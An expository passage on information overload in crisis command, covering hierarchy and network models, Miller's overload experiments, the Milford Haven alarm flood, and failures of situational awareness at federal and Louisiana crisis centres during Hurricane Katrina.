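The economist Luis Garicano modelled a hierarchy as a series of filters in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), whereas in Radner's model staff combine every report. Training everyone to solve every problem would cost too much, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a smaller group who know more. That group sends what it can't solve to the level above, so the people at the top see only the rarest and hardest problems. Whoever receives a question spends time on it, even if they don't know the answer.

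This arrangement keeps most problems from reaching the top in ordinary times, but it works less well when the problems are unfamiliar. Suppose a region has 1,000 problems a day. Districts solve 80 per cent and pass up 200, and the county solves 80 per cent of those and passes up 40. A national team that can handle 60 a day can easily keep up. Then an unfamiliar disaster brings the same number of problems, but each level can solve only 60 per cent of what it receives. Now 400 reach the county and 160 reach the national team, four times as many as before. With another level in between, the number reaching the national team would rise eightfold, from 8 to 64.

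Garicano's theory also implies that easier communication encourages people to ask for help instead of learning to solve problems themselves. This may be efficient for a firm, but in a disaster it leaves people in the field less able to manage when the experts are busy or the telephones fail. Applying the theory to emergencies is also difficult because people refer a problem upward only if they realise they can't solve it. If an officer wrongly thinks a river wall is sound, he won't report it, and the commanders at the top will have a short list of problems without knowing that the wall is failing.

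### Links that bypass the top

Radner and Garicano describe information moving up a hierarchy, but people in a crisis also need information from colleagues in other branches. If they can only get it through their superiors, the people at the top end up relaying messages between branches. Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) simulated this problem in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks* and tested which extra connections would relieve it.

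Dodds and colleagues started with a strict hierarchy of about 3,900 people on six levels, in which everyone above the bottom level had five subordinates. In each of a thousand time steps, the whole organisation sent an average of ten messages. Each message went from person to person until it reached its target. Everyone knew roughly where the target was in the organisation and passed the message to whichever of their contacts was closest to it. If no contact was closer, they passed it to their superior. The researchers then measured the share of all messages that passed through the busiest person.

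The strict hierarchy has trouble because every message between its five main divisions must pass through the single person at the top. If messages are equally likely to be for anyone, about four in five are for someone outside the sender's division.

The researchers added links between people in five patterns. They also estimated how large each kind of organisation could grow before its busiest member had more messages than they could handle, assuming people had the same capacity in every case.

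| Pattern | Where the extra links go | Approximate maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Between any two people | 1,600 |
| Local team | Between people with the same immediate superior | 1,800 |
| Random interdivisional | Between people in different main divisions | 2,400 |
| Core-periphery | Mostly among people near the top | 5,500 |
| Multiscale | At every level, but most densely near the top | 9,300 |

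With the multiscale pattern, about one extra link per person achieved nearly all the reduction in load on the busiest person, although more than seven million pairs could have been linked. The random and local team patterns needed roughly ten times as many links to reduce that load by as much. The core-periphery pattern sometimes did as well as the multiscale one, but a small change in where the links went could make it much worse, and adding links sometimes increased the load on the busiest person.

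Dodds and colleagues also removed people from the top downwards to see when the organisation broke apart. The local-team network did worst, because its links never connected different branches. The multiscale network held together until four of its six levels had been removed. This matters for a crisis centre that could lose its own power or telephones.

The extra links make no difference when people need to talk only to their own team, and in an unchanging environment the plain hierarchy is best because it needs the fewest links. The simulation also covers only messages, not decisions. A district officer could get a map from the next district without going through the county, but only a minister could consent to sending troops. Side links can therefore spare the top the messages it would merely pass on, but not the matters that need its authority.

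### Too little capacity or too little time

Economists once explained the limits of central coordination mainly by overload. In 1934 Nicholas Kaldor argued that an enterprise's coordinator must compare each decision with all the others, so every decision must pass through "a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner quote him, but in their model the problem is delay more than overload. Combining the information takes time, and sharing the work among more people can't remove all of that time.

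For an emergency, the difference shows up when the decision cycle is split into its parts:

decision cycle = reporting + waiting + deciding + acting

Suppose the care home needs a helicopter. A report takes 20 minutes to reach the duty officer, the decision takes 6 minutes, and the helicopter takes 30 minutes to arrive. If nobody else is waiting, the cycle takes 56 minutes. At the end of the four-hour surge, two hours of waiting lengthen the cycle to almost three hours.

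If the water will reach the bedrooms in two hours, the centre has too little capacity. A second officer working through the same list from the start would have cut the average wait to about 8 minutes and the cycle to 64 minutes, which is soon enough. Letting lower levels settle more matters would also have worked.

If the water will reach the bedrooms in 40 minutes, the centre can't get help there in time, because its cycle takes 56 minutes even with no waiting. Extra officers can shorten only the waiting. An inquiry that found a long backlog that night might recommend more staff, but the residents would still be in danger the next time. The cycle itself has to be shorter. For instance, the fire officer could have permission to call the helicopter directly as soon as the road to the home floods. This is a pre-authorised action, a step that people or machines may take without asking once a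 stated condition is met. It removes the 26 minutes of reporting and deciding, so the helicopter arrives after 30 minutes, ten minutes before the water.

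## What do people and teams do when more arrives than they can handle?

Duty officers who fall behind hurry, guess, put requests off or stop answering the telephone. The queueing formula omits these responses because it assumes that an officer settles ten matters an hour however long the list grows. Some of the responses protect the people at the top, but others leave them with a false picture of the emergency. Laboratory experiments provide the most precise evidence, but they resemble a real flood the least.

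### Miller's overload experiments

James G. Miller, director of the Mental Health Research Institute at the University of Michigan, proposed in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960) that living systems of every size respond to overload in much the same way. He surveyed more than a thousand articles and found similar performance curves for nerve cells and for people, but almost no one had compared the two.

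*Applications of Living Systems Theory* (Miller and Miller, 1992) describes tests in which specialists sent signals at increasing speed through single nerve fibres from frogs, the optic tracts of rats, people working alone, groups of three, and laboratory "organizations" of nine people. They measured input and output in bits per second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

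One version of the nine-person organisation looked rather like a small crisis centre. Four people watched different sequences of visual signals and passed them to two colleagues, who relayed them to two people in another room. Those two forwarded the signals to the ninth person, who compared them and decided for the whole organisation.

At all five levels, output rose with input, levelled off at the system's capacity, and then fell towards zero as input kept rising. Each higher level passed on fewer bits per second than the one below it, so nine people in a chain handled less than one person alone.

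The falling part of the curve makes a backlog much more dangerous. Suppose a duty officer settles ten matters an hour when the list is short, but only seven once more than twenty are waiting, because colleagues keep ringing to ask about their requests. The officer normally keeps up with eight arrivals an hour, but then a brief surge leaves thirty matters waiting. Even after arrivals return to eight an hour, the officer falls behind by one an hour and won't recover until arrivals drop below seven or somebody else takes part of the list.

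### Seven responses to overload

Miller listed the ways people respond as they approach their capacity. He thought these responses let output decline gradually instead of collapsing.

| Response | What people do | Example in the flooded county's crisis centre |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave messages unprocessed, with no rule for choosing which | An officer with ninety unread emails never opens the one about the care home |
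| Error | Process a message wrongly | A boat goes to Mill Lane instead of Mill Road |
| Queuing | Put messages aside until there is a lull | Requests for sandbags wait for the night shift |
| Filtering | Deal with some kinds of message and ignore others | The centre takes only reports of danger to life |
| Approximation | Give a less exact answer | The situation report gives "several streets" instead of the addresses |
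| Multiple channels | Share the messages among people working in parallel | One officer takes medical requests and another takes requests for boats |
| Escape | Leave, or cut off the messages | An officer takes the telephone off the hook |

Only multiple channels increase the number of messages the centre can handle, and they require a second person with authority to decide. Queuing keeps every message but delays it. Filtering loses some messages, but the centre can tell the districts its rule, so a district with a blocked road knows to look for help elsewhere. Omission gives no such warning, so the people at the care home think the county has their request while the officer doesn't know it exists. An inquiry might later find only a short backlog and conclude that the centre had coped, when the backlog was short because staff had ignored half the messages.

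### How much applies outside the laboratory

Bergström (1995), in *Information input overload, does it exist?*, did not find the collapse that Miller described. Seven individual university students and five groups of students solved simple mathematical problems, with less time allowed in each round. Both the individuals and the groups became confused at a critical speed, but their output then rose slowly instead of falling to zero. Bergström concluded that output depends partly on emotional reactions and that the process may be more complex than Miller thought. With so few participants, the experiment is weak evidence about exactly how output changes with speed, but it does support the idea that people become confused at a certain point.

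Practice also increases how much a person can handle. In a 1959 experiment by Mowbray and Rhoades, people pressed a button whenever a light came on. They were slower at first with four possible lights than with two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. This suggests that crisis centres benefit from rehearsing, although rehearsal helps most with the kinds of message staff have seen before.

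Rudd and Rudd reviewed the wider research in *Coping with Information Load* (1986) and found mixed results. In some experiments with small groups, decisions got worse as more information arrived, but in others they became more accurate. Early studies of shoppers reported that too much information led to worse choices, but later work and a reanalysis of the early data generally found the opposite. Only one of the studies of clinical psychologists making diagnoses found an overload effect.

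The shoppers and psychologists had no time limit, which probably explains much of the difference. According to Rudd and Rudd, many overload experiments made people process a fixed amount of information in a fixed time, whereas people normally choose what to read and ignore the rest. Library users, for example, read the first few sources they find and stop when they have enough.

Conditions in a crisis centre fall somewhere between those of the laboratory and the library. Staff can choose which reports to open, but not how fast they must work. Ignoring a report can also do much more harm than missing a journal article, since an officer who stops after five reports may miss the only one about a failing river wall.

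Some laboratory work also suggests how to prepare for overload. In experiments that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1958, people heard two voices ask different questions at the same time. They could generally answer the right question if they knew in advance which voice to attend to, but did much worse if they were told afterwards. By the same logic, a centre should decide which reports will have priority before they start to arrive.

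There is some evidence that real organisations also collapse under overload. Richard Meier described how the American Stock Exchange's handling of information broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled. Stock orders follow a standard form and need little interpretation, so a crisis centre would find the same increase harder to handle.

### Narrower attention and tighter control

Miller's subjects had too many signals but were in no danger. In an emergency, people are also afraid of what will happen and of being blamed for it. Charles Hermann's *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations* (1963) considered how this affects an organisation. Like Boin and 't Hart, Hermann defined a crisis by threat and urgency, but he added surprise as a third condition.

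Hermann proposed that a crisis reduces the number of channels through which an organisation collects and distributes information, and that it leaves decisions to fewer or more senior people. The stress may also lead some members to withdraw and may set departments against one another. Hermann offered these as propositions for other researchers to test.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, developed a broader theory from research on individuals, groups and organisations. Their threat-rigidity thesis is that under threat, people attend to fewer sources of information and rely more on what they already believe, while control becomes more concentrated at the top. Together these effects make an organisation fall back on familiar behaviour. That can work well against a familiar danger, such as a river that floods every winter, but it is dangerous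 when the old response no longer fits the situation.

The two effects combine badly at the top of a crisis command system. If the flooded county's commander takes back decisions about boats from the districts, and stops reading the engineers' reports to find time for them, the commander may be overloaded with decisions while knowing less about the river walls.

*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment that tested the part of the thesis about control. The experiment involved 120 people in 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power, and examined whether influence would centre on the leader or the expert. Team members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was not. The teams were likely to reach the correct choice in discussion whoever had the most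 influence.

This is evidence against a strong version of the thesis, that people with formal power always take over in a crisis. It is less useful for testing a weaker version, that control becomes more concentrated than usual, because asking who had the most influence will produce a name even if three people shared it almost equally. The teams were also small enough for everyone to hear the expert. A minister in London can't easily judge the competence of an engineer in a flooded town, or even know that the engineer disagrees with the county's summary.

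A more realistic exercise suggests that teams need more than a willingness to share information. According to Psych Safety's *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018) video-recorded twelve crisis management teams during a simulated emergency at the Port of Rotterdam. The exercise lasted about three hours and involved a large traffic accident, leaking chemicals and casualties. Fire, police and medical officers each knew only part of what had happened. The researchers coded the teams' communication in ten-second intervals and found that the order in which people shared information predicted performance, but the amount did not. Twelve teams are too few to settle the matter, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a struggling team just needs to talk more.

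### The Milford Haven alarm flood

Industrial control rooms provide some of the best measurements of overload in a real emergency, because computers record every alarm. In an alarm flood, a fault sets off more alarms than the operators can handle. One well-known case preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

A lightning storm that morning disrupted the refinery, and the operators spent the next several hours trying to bring part of it back under control. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated the accident, a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out. The liquid eventually overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, where a pipe broke and released about twenty tonnes of flammable material. The explosion injured 26 people, none of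 them seriously.

In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond. The investigators found that there were too many alarms and that the system ranked them poorly, so the important ones did not stand out.

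The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, later published guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. It recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation.

| Alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset | What the guidance expects |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | An operator should manage |
| 20 to 100 | An operator will find it hard to cope |
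| More than 100 | An operator will probably stop using the alarm system |

The alarms at Milford Haven came to about 125 for each of the two operators in ten minutes, which is in the worst band. An operator who silences alarms without reading them is using two of Miller's responses, omission and escape. This may be sensible if most of the alarms are useless, but it leaves the operator without a warning system when it is most needed.

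The control system was also displaying false information about the valve, so fewer alarms would not have solved the whole problem. To discover the error, the operators needed to compare the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it. The investigators criticised the control room's displays for lacking an overview of the process, which would have made this comparison easier. The excess of alarms and the false information about the valve each made the other problem harder to solve.

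The guideline's numbers don't apply directly to a crisis centre, because an alarm takes seconds to read, while a request for a helicopter may take half an hour to settle, and a centre can ask a caller to explain. But a crisis centre can have the same basic design flaw, in which one problem produces many separate messages. Each Milford Haven alarm reported one abnormal reading, and a single fault could set off dozens of them. Similarly, one failed river wall can lead to separate reports of flooded homes, blocked roads and lost electricity, which the centre may treat as unrelated until somebody connects them.

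### Overload in emergency operations centres

The people who have to make such connections in a crisis centre often don't work together at other times. For *Information flow during crisis management*, Militello, Patterson and Bowman (2007) observed two county-level exercises in the United States. Representatives of local government, the fire and police services, hospitals, utilities and the Red Cross formed a temporary team. They had to find resources for responders at the scene, coordinate the transport of casualties, keep track of deaths and set up shelters.

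A team like this can easily multiply its own messages. If a shelter loses power, its manager may call the Red Cross representative while the police call theirs and a resident calls the electricity company. The centre then has three requests, though the shelter needs only one generator. If nobody notices, the centre may send three, or each representative may assume another is dealing with the request.

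Staff are more likely to notice if they know their own jobs and each other's. *Organizational Characteristics of A Disaster Call Center* reconstructs nineteen days of events at a call centre during a real flood, using the researcher's participation in its work, interviews with staff and newspaper reports. It treats familiarity with roles as one of the influences on how well the centre managed information.

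Digital tools have made roles less clear. Roberts, Misra and Tang, in *Crisis Governance, Emergency Management, and the Digital Revolution*, distinguish role ambiguity, where a job's demands are poorly defined, from role conflict, where they are incompatible. American emergency managers once mainly sent messages to the public. Now the public also writes to them by text, email and social media, and expects quick answers. A manager may therefore have to correct a rumour on Facebook while arranging an evacuation, without knowing which task should come first. County emergency managers told interviewers that they struggled to cope with more digital communication and to keep work separate from home.

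In a survey that Roberts and colleagues discuss, county emergency managers spent about fifty hours a week online, nearly a fifth of it on email. Those who felt more overloaded by digital demands also reported more stress, and managers with more stress tended to be less inclined to think analytically. Roberts and colleagues want larger samples before drawing firm conclusions. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a manager who dislikes analysing problems may find the same number of emails more stressful.

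Most of the evidence that interruptions cause mistakes comes from outside crisis command. In laboratory experiments, people make errors when they resume a task after an interruption. A smartphone notification can worsen performance on a demanding task even if the person tries to ignore it. In a 2014 study, KC found that hospital emergency doctors who juggled more patients made fewer conclusive diagnoses and had more patients come back within 24 hours. An officer running a crisis centre has to switch between problems in much the same way, though nobody has measured the effect there as precisely.

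Large numbers of messages from the public can overwhelm a whole response. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, many residents used mobile phones to ask for help. Roberts and colleagues describe responders who felt overwhelmed and could not read the messages critically because they lacked the resources to filter them.

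## What went wrong at the centre during Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast of the United States on the morning of 29 August 2005. Most of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind about 350 miles of levees, embankments that hold back the Mississippi River and the surrounding lakes. Several levees and floodwalls gave way, and about 80 per cent of the city flooded within about eighteen hours. The storm killed more than 1,300 people, according to the White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

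The Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington had the job of following the disaster for the federal government. It was the crisis centre of the Department of Homeland Security, which also included FEMA. During a hurricane it sent situation reports to the department's leaders and the White House at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m., and short "Spot Reports" on breaking news in between. (All times here are Central, the time in New Orleans, which is an hour behind Washington.)

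At 5 p.m. on the day of the storm, the centre wrote that preliminary reports indicated the levees "have not been breached", though an assessment was still pending. This was the last report Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, received that day, and he went to bed believing it. *Lack of Situational Awareness*, chapter 19 of the Senate investigators' report on the disaster, traces how the mistake happened.

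The mistake mattered because a broken levee is much worse than an overflowing one. Overflow stops once the water outside falls, and New Orleans had pumps to remove what had come in. But water keeps coming through a breach until it is level with the lake. A House of Representatives committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* that if breaches had flooded a large part of New Orleans, everyone still there would have to leave, so any delay in confirming the breaches would delay the evacuation.

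### Monday morning and afternoon

The first report of a breach came nearly nine hours before the centre told its readers that the levees were intact. The table lists the main warnings that *Lack of Situational Awareness* documents for those hours and whether each reached the centre.

| Time | Source | Warning | Did it reach the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | National Weather Service, New Orleans office | Levee breach on the Industrial Canal | No record of it |
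| 8:36 to 9:19 a.m. | Emails within FEMA | Industrial Canal levee has failed, people in attics, pumps failing | Apparently not |
| 9:00 a.m. | Department adviser in New Orleans | Major flooding, people trapped in attics | Yes |
| 10:13 a.m. | White House Homeland Security Council | Levee reportedly breached, 6 to 8 feet of water in the Ninth Ward | Apparently not |
| 10:17 a.m. | Department adviser in Baton Rouge | Heavy flooding, people calling from attics and roofs | Yes |
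| 10:41 a.m. | Transportation Security Administration | Levee broken on the Industrial Canal | Yes |
| 10:51 a.m. | Email within FEMA | Fire department reports a 20-foot breach at the 17th Street Canal | Apparently not |
| 11:40 a.m. | National Weather Service, New Orleans office | Life-threatening flooding, take an axe into the attic to cut a way out | No record of it |
| 12:51 p.m. | Coast Guard | Levee breached, 3 to 8 feet of water in the Ninth Ward | Yes |
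| 1:14 p.m. | Department adviser | Fire department reports a breach at the 17th Street Canal | Yes |
| 4:00 p.m. | National Weather Service, regional headquarters | Breaches at both canals, much of downtown under water | Yes |

By early afternoon, three separate reports of a broken levee had reached the centre. The Defense Department's desk there forwarded the fourth, from the weather service's regional headquarters, to the Pentagon, so that report was certainly in the building. The Senate chapter times the forwarded email at 5:25 p.m., but one of its notes labels this as Eastern time. If the note is right, the email left the centre at 4:25 p.m. New Orleans time, 35 minutes before the centre reported that the levees had held.

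Some entries in the last column are uncertain because the department refused to give investigators the emails of the centre's individual desks. The weather service's parent agency had a desk there, and its staff may well have received the local bulletins. Matthew Broderick, the retired Marine general who directed the centre, testified at a hearing in February 2006 that he assumed they had (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Hurricane Katrina*, 2007). If he was right, those bulletins reached the centre and were lost inside it.

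The centre also issued two Spot Reports of its own that morning. At 8:25 it passed on a statement by the mayor, Ray Nagin, that water was coming over the levees in the Ninth Ward. At 10:22 it reported rising water at a National Guard barracks there and said nobody knew whether the levee had broken or overflowed. Staff had therefore identified the right question by mid-morning, but the answer they published did not match the several they had by the afternoon.

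The idea that the levees had held seems to have come from a single conversation during FEMA's 11 a.m. video conference, which a senior watch officer at the centre monitored. When a White House official asked about the levees, Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana mentioned an unconfirmed report, said she thought the levee had not been breached, and warned that this could change. The Senate investigators found no other source for the idea.

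Her answer then lost its qualifications. A log of White House documents in *A Failure of Initiative* shows that the White House received a report from the centre at about 1:20 p.m. with the line "No levee failures reported". The White House's review quotes similar wording from the department's summary of the conference. By 5 p.m. the governor's guess was being attributed to "preliminary reports", as if there had been several. This is an example of March and Simon's uncertainty absorption.

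### The Spot Reports that leaders did not read

The centre issued accurate information less than two hours later. A Spot Report at 6:35 p.m., based on information from the Army Corps of Engineers, described a small breach at the 17th Street Canal, a second breach elsewhere and pumps that were not working. Another at 9:30 p.m. described a quarter-mile breach, at least two thirds of the city under water, and floating bodies. A third, at 10:47 p.m., estimated that the flood had affected 136,000 homes.

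All three went out by email to long lists of officials, few of whom remembered seeing them. Chertoff didn't use email, and nobody telephoned him from the centre, although he later wrote that it could reach him by telephone at any hour. Two other emails were more direct. Chertoff's chief of staff received one at 8:29 p.m. about extensive flooding, and his deputy received one at 10:05 p.m. about a 200-yard gap in a levee, but neither man recalled seeing his message that night. Broderick told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he had 500 to 600 emails on his own computer, so officials' inboxes may have been overloaded even if the centre was not.

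The format of the reports made this worse. Witnesses told the Senate investigators that they considered situation reports more authoritative than Spot Reports. This is usually sensible, since staff have more time to check a scheduled report. But on Monday night it meant that one false statement in a situation report outweighed three accurate Spot Reports. When investigators showed Broderick the 6:35 p.m. report, he said it wouldn't have excited him because, according to the 5 p.m. report, there were no breaches.

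Officials also discounted the later reports because of who had written them. Broderick asked whether anyone had counted the 136,000 homes. His deputy, Frank DiFalco, noted that the 9:30 p.m. account came from a public affairs official and wanted to know what the engineers were saying, although the centre had sent out the engineers' information in a Spot Report three hours earlier.

### Up to seventeen hours old

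Even if the centre had shown perfect judgement, its timetable would have meant that the information in its situation reports was hours old. FEMA's contribution was due three hours before each report, and FEMA's staff had to submit their material internally two hours before that, so the cut-off for the 5 p.m. report was noon.

FEMA's information was five hours old when it reached readers of the situation reports, and new information came only every twelve hours. The newest they had was therefore seventeen hours old just before each new report, and eleven hours old on average. If a levee broke just after noon on Monday and FEMA's contribution was the only source, readers would learn of it at 5 a.m. on Tuesday. By then the eighteen-hour flood could have been nearly over.

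A different timetable would have helped. The first row below is the one the centre used, and the others are alternatives.

| Lag before each report | Interval between reports | Age on arrival | Age just before the next report | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 12 hours | 5 hours | 17 hours | 11 hours |
| 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 1 hour | 13 hours | 7 hours |
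| 1 hour | 6 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours | 4 hours |

Cutting the lag to an hour would have improved the average slightly more than doubling the number of reports would have. The longer lag allowed more time for checking, but the extra time did not prevent the error on Monday.

The lag explains only part of the failure. By noon FEMA staff already had emails about breaches at both canals, and the centre had a report of one from the Transportation Security Administration. A report with a noon cut-off would have understated the flood, but it should still have mentioned a broken levee. FEMA's deadlines also didn't apply to the Coast Guard's message or the department's own advisers.

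The weather service's 4 p.m. report did not make it into the centre's 5 p.m. situation report, either because it arrived too late or because nobody used it. The centre copied the weather service's account of the breaches word for word into its next situation report, at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, when the account was thirteen hours old.

### An eyewitness the White House did not believe

Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA public affairs official, was the agency's only employee in New Orleans when the storm hit. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006) that he was in the city's emergency centre at about 11 a.m. when someone reported the break at the 17th Street Canal. He called FEMA's headquarters, where staff reacted with "shock and disbelief".

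That evening he went up twice in Coast Guard helicopters, for about ten minutes and then for 45. He saw the break himself and estimated that 80 per cent of the city was under water. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, Coast Guard officers had taken him because they thought he had a direct line to the White House and could get the news to Washington faster than their own chain of command.

Bahamonde landed at about 7 p.m. and telephoned Michael Brown, the director of FEMA. He also asked for a conference call to brief everyone else. Five minutes later a colleague rang back to ask how sure he was, because there was "some pushback" about holding the call. Bahamonde replied that he had never been so sure of anything in his life.

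The House committee found that the White House did not consider his account confirmed for "11 more hours". The committee seems to have counted from a Central time to an Eastern one without converting, so the delay was closer to ten and a half hours.

| Event | Central time | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Bahamonde lands and calls Brown | About 7:00 p.m. | |
| The centre's Spot Report carries his account | 9:30 p.m. | 2 hours 30 minutes |
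| The White House receives the Spot Report | 11:02 p.m. | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| The White House receives the situation report it treats as confirmation | 5:33 a.m. | 6 hours 31 minutes |

More than 60 per cent of the delay came after Bahamonde's account had reached the White House. Faster messages would have cut at most the first four hours of it. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, told the House committee that an earlier Army Corps of Engineers report had not confirmed a breach and that Bahamonde's account was "just Marty's observation". He also said that a breach is hard to tell from an overflow.

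The 5 a.m. situation report finally persuaded the White House. Its description of the breaches was copied from the weather service, which had written it at 4 p.m. on Monday, before Bahamonde took off. White House officials had set aside a recent eyewitness account and then accepted an older description because it came in a situation report.

Their own staff had also warned them earlier. *Government Response*, the Senate report's chapter on the White House, describes the Homeland Security Council's 10:13 a.m. report of a broken levee. Its recipients included Rapuano and the deputy chief of staff, Joe Hagin. The council quoted the operations centre in the report but apparently did not send the centre a copy. The confirmation came more than nineteen hours after the council's report.

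The House committee concluded that the White House "did not suffer from a lack of information". Its homeland security staff were receiving more than twenty kinds of document, from pipeline reports to Red Cross summaries. They later gave the committee 16,482 pages, in which almost every document appeared many times. One important email could easily get lost in so much repetition. But Rapuano's explanation was that officials doubted Bahamonde's account, and they would have had the same doubts with fewer documents.

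### The crowd at the Convention Center

The federal centre was also slow to discover that thousands of people had gathered at the New Orleans Convention Center without enough food or water. Nobody had stocked the building with supplies. The Senate investigators wrote that Mayor Nagin opened it as a shelter on Tuesday, when the Superdome stadium became overcrowded, and apparently failed to inform other officials. According to the White House's review, however, people went there on their own because it was a large building on high ground.

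National Guard patrols found a crowd of about 15,000 at the Convention Center on Wednesday, and television reporters described thousands of people there that night. Broderick heard about them on Wednesday evening, but his staff confused the Convention Center with the Superdome and were still sorting this out on Thursday. Chertoff learned of the crowd from a radio interviewer on Thursday afternoon. At first he dismissed the reports as rumour or "someone's anecdotal version of something".

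Broderick then sent someone to look, which is normally a good remedy when the centre lacks information. By his account, the head of the Federal Protective Service went on Thursday and reported about a thousand people, with food and water available. Broderick thought the man had misjudged the size of the building and sent him back on Friday. The man's own recollection did not match the documents or other witnesses' accounts. According to the White House log, the department reported early on Friday that officers had walked round the outside and found about 1,000 people. Seven hours later, it reported 25,000 people, with limited food and water.

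The first visit may have made things worse, because an official who had been to the building seemed more reliable than television coverage. A better instruction would have been to go inside and count, or to ask the National Guard, whose patrols had found the crowd the day before. The centre's reports did not mention the crowd until Friday morning, and apart from the sick and injured, nobody left by official transport until Saturday.

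### Seventy-five pages in Baton Rouge

Louisiana's crisis centre in Baton Rouge was much closer to the disaster and had a different problem, which was too much information. Local responders reported to it constantly because they depended on it for help. Information also came from state police, National Guard patrols and flights, television, and even callers in other states.

Staff compiled all this into situation reports several times a day. According to *Lack of Situational Awareness*, the report grew from nine pages on Sunday morning to 75 by Wednesday evening. At two minutes a page, the first would take 18 minutes to read and the second two and a half hours. An official who read three reports of the longer length in a day would spend seven and a half hours on them. Lieutenant Colonel William Doran, who ran the state centre's operations, testified that staff were "rapidly overwhelmed" as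 they tried to separate good information from bad and set priorities.

Emergency calls were the clearest example. The state centre had no plan for recording the locations of people who rang 911, so staff transferred the calls to Robbie Duthu, the representative of the wildlife and fisheries department. He and geologists at Louisiana State University plotted the calls on a map, which went to rescue teams every day. Rescuers could use the map more quickly than a long list of separate calls. But Duthu had to invent the system during the flood, and because there was only one map a day, some callers could wait many hours to appear on it.

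The state also lacked some important information. It was slow to learn that rescuers were leaving people at a motorway junction, and its logistics managers didn't know when supplies had been sent or had arrived. Doran knew little about the Convention Center beyond what he saw on television and heard occasionally from security officers.

Broken communications caused some of the trouble at the centre. The storm knocked out 38 emergency call centres and disconnected more than three million telephone lines, and the state's emergency radio system failed. A Louisiana state senator described people putting written messages in bottles and dropping them from helicopters. The state centre could therefore have too many messages from places with working telephones and none from places without them. Shorter reports would have eased the overload but would not have supplied the missing information.

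### Why the federal centre was wrong

The reports that reached the centre differed on how bad the flood was, but only the governor's cautious remark suggested that the levees had held. The documents therefore give little support to department officials' claim that conflicting reports were to blame. Broderick remembered other reports of no breaches, but he may have been remembering summaries of the governor's remark, including his own centre's.

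Broderick also made a better argument when he testified that staff did not know whether water was coming through the levees or over them, whether engineers could quickly plug a gap, or whether the pumps could keep up. According to the White House's review, a breach and an overflow can indeed look the same from outside. These were good reasons to describe the breaches as unconfirmed. But the centre reported that the levees were intact, which nobody had confirmed either. It could have written that several agencies had reported breaches and that staff were still checking.

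Waiting for certainty caused further delays on Tuesday. Broderick arrived at about 6 a.m. and realised the situation was grave, but wanted firmer facts before calling in the group of senior officials who were meant to coordinate the federal response. Robert Stephan, who led that group, learned of the levee breaches at about 11:30 a.m. Broderick told the senators that he should have informed Stephan sooner, and that if leaders had not received the news, "it was my responsibility and my fault".

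Officials' expectations seem to have done more harm than contradictory reports. Several officials told investigators that reports of flooding were "typical" or "standard" after a hurricane. Reports of a catastrophe did not stand out because they used the same word, "flooding", as reports of an ordinary storm. The details should have corrected that impression, since the adviser in New Orleans had written that the water was already ten feet high. Some officials kept their first belief for months. In January 2006, DiFalco told investigators that he still didn't know whether the levees had broken on the Monday.

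The department's other main explanation was that FEMA had withheld information. There is good evidence for this. Brown said that telephoning Chertoff "would have wasted my time", and he reported to the White House instead. Broderick testified that when he rang FEMA on Monday to find out what was happening, a senior official told him he would get one report in the morning and one in the evening. Each man had a reason to blame the other, but FEMA apparently never forwarded the emails about the levees, which supports Broderick's complaint.

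FEMA alone could not have hidden the flood from the centre, because the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard, the weather service and the department's own advisers had all sent warnings. Nine of the centre's Spot Reports that Monday drew on information from FEMA, and the Senate investigators found no independent evidence that anyone at FEMA besides Brown had deliberately restricted it. Brown himself called the storm a catastrophic disaster on CNN at 8 p.m.

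The lack of a plan explains more of what went wrong. Broderick acknowledged that the centre had not planned how to gather information during Katrina, although it made such plans for events like the Super Bowl. It would normally have sent its own people and communications equipment with the senior federal official at the scene. This time it relied on Brown, because he could use FEMA's resources. But FEMA had only Bahamonde in the city when the storm hit.

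The same omission affected the reports that did arrive. Neither Broderick nor DiFalco knew that the department had two advisers in Louisiana, or that the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard had reported a levee breach. Broderick didn't know whether anyone was responsible for checking the local weather offices. A list of sources, with a named person to read each one and tell the director about any breach, might have prevented the false report without new technology or more information from New Orleans.

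That evening Broderick saw people on television drinking and celebrating in the French Quarter, and concluded that the flooding might be isolated. The French Quarter is on higher ground and was one of the few areas that stayed mostly dry. He said this was all he had personally seen of conditions in the city. He remembered it in connection with leaving work that evening, so it probably doesn't explain the 5 p.m. report, but it helps to explain why he didn't question that report afterwards. At 6 p.m. CNN had described water up to the eaves of houses. Department officials told investigators that they distrusted alarming news coverage because early reports are often wrong, but Broderick did not apply that caution to the reassuring coverage of the French Quarter.

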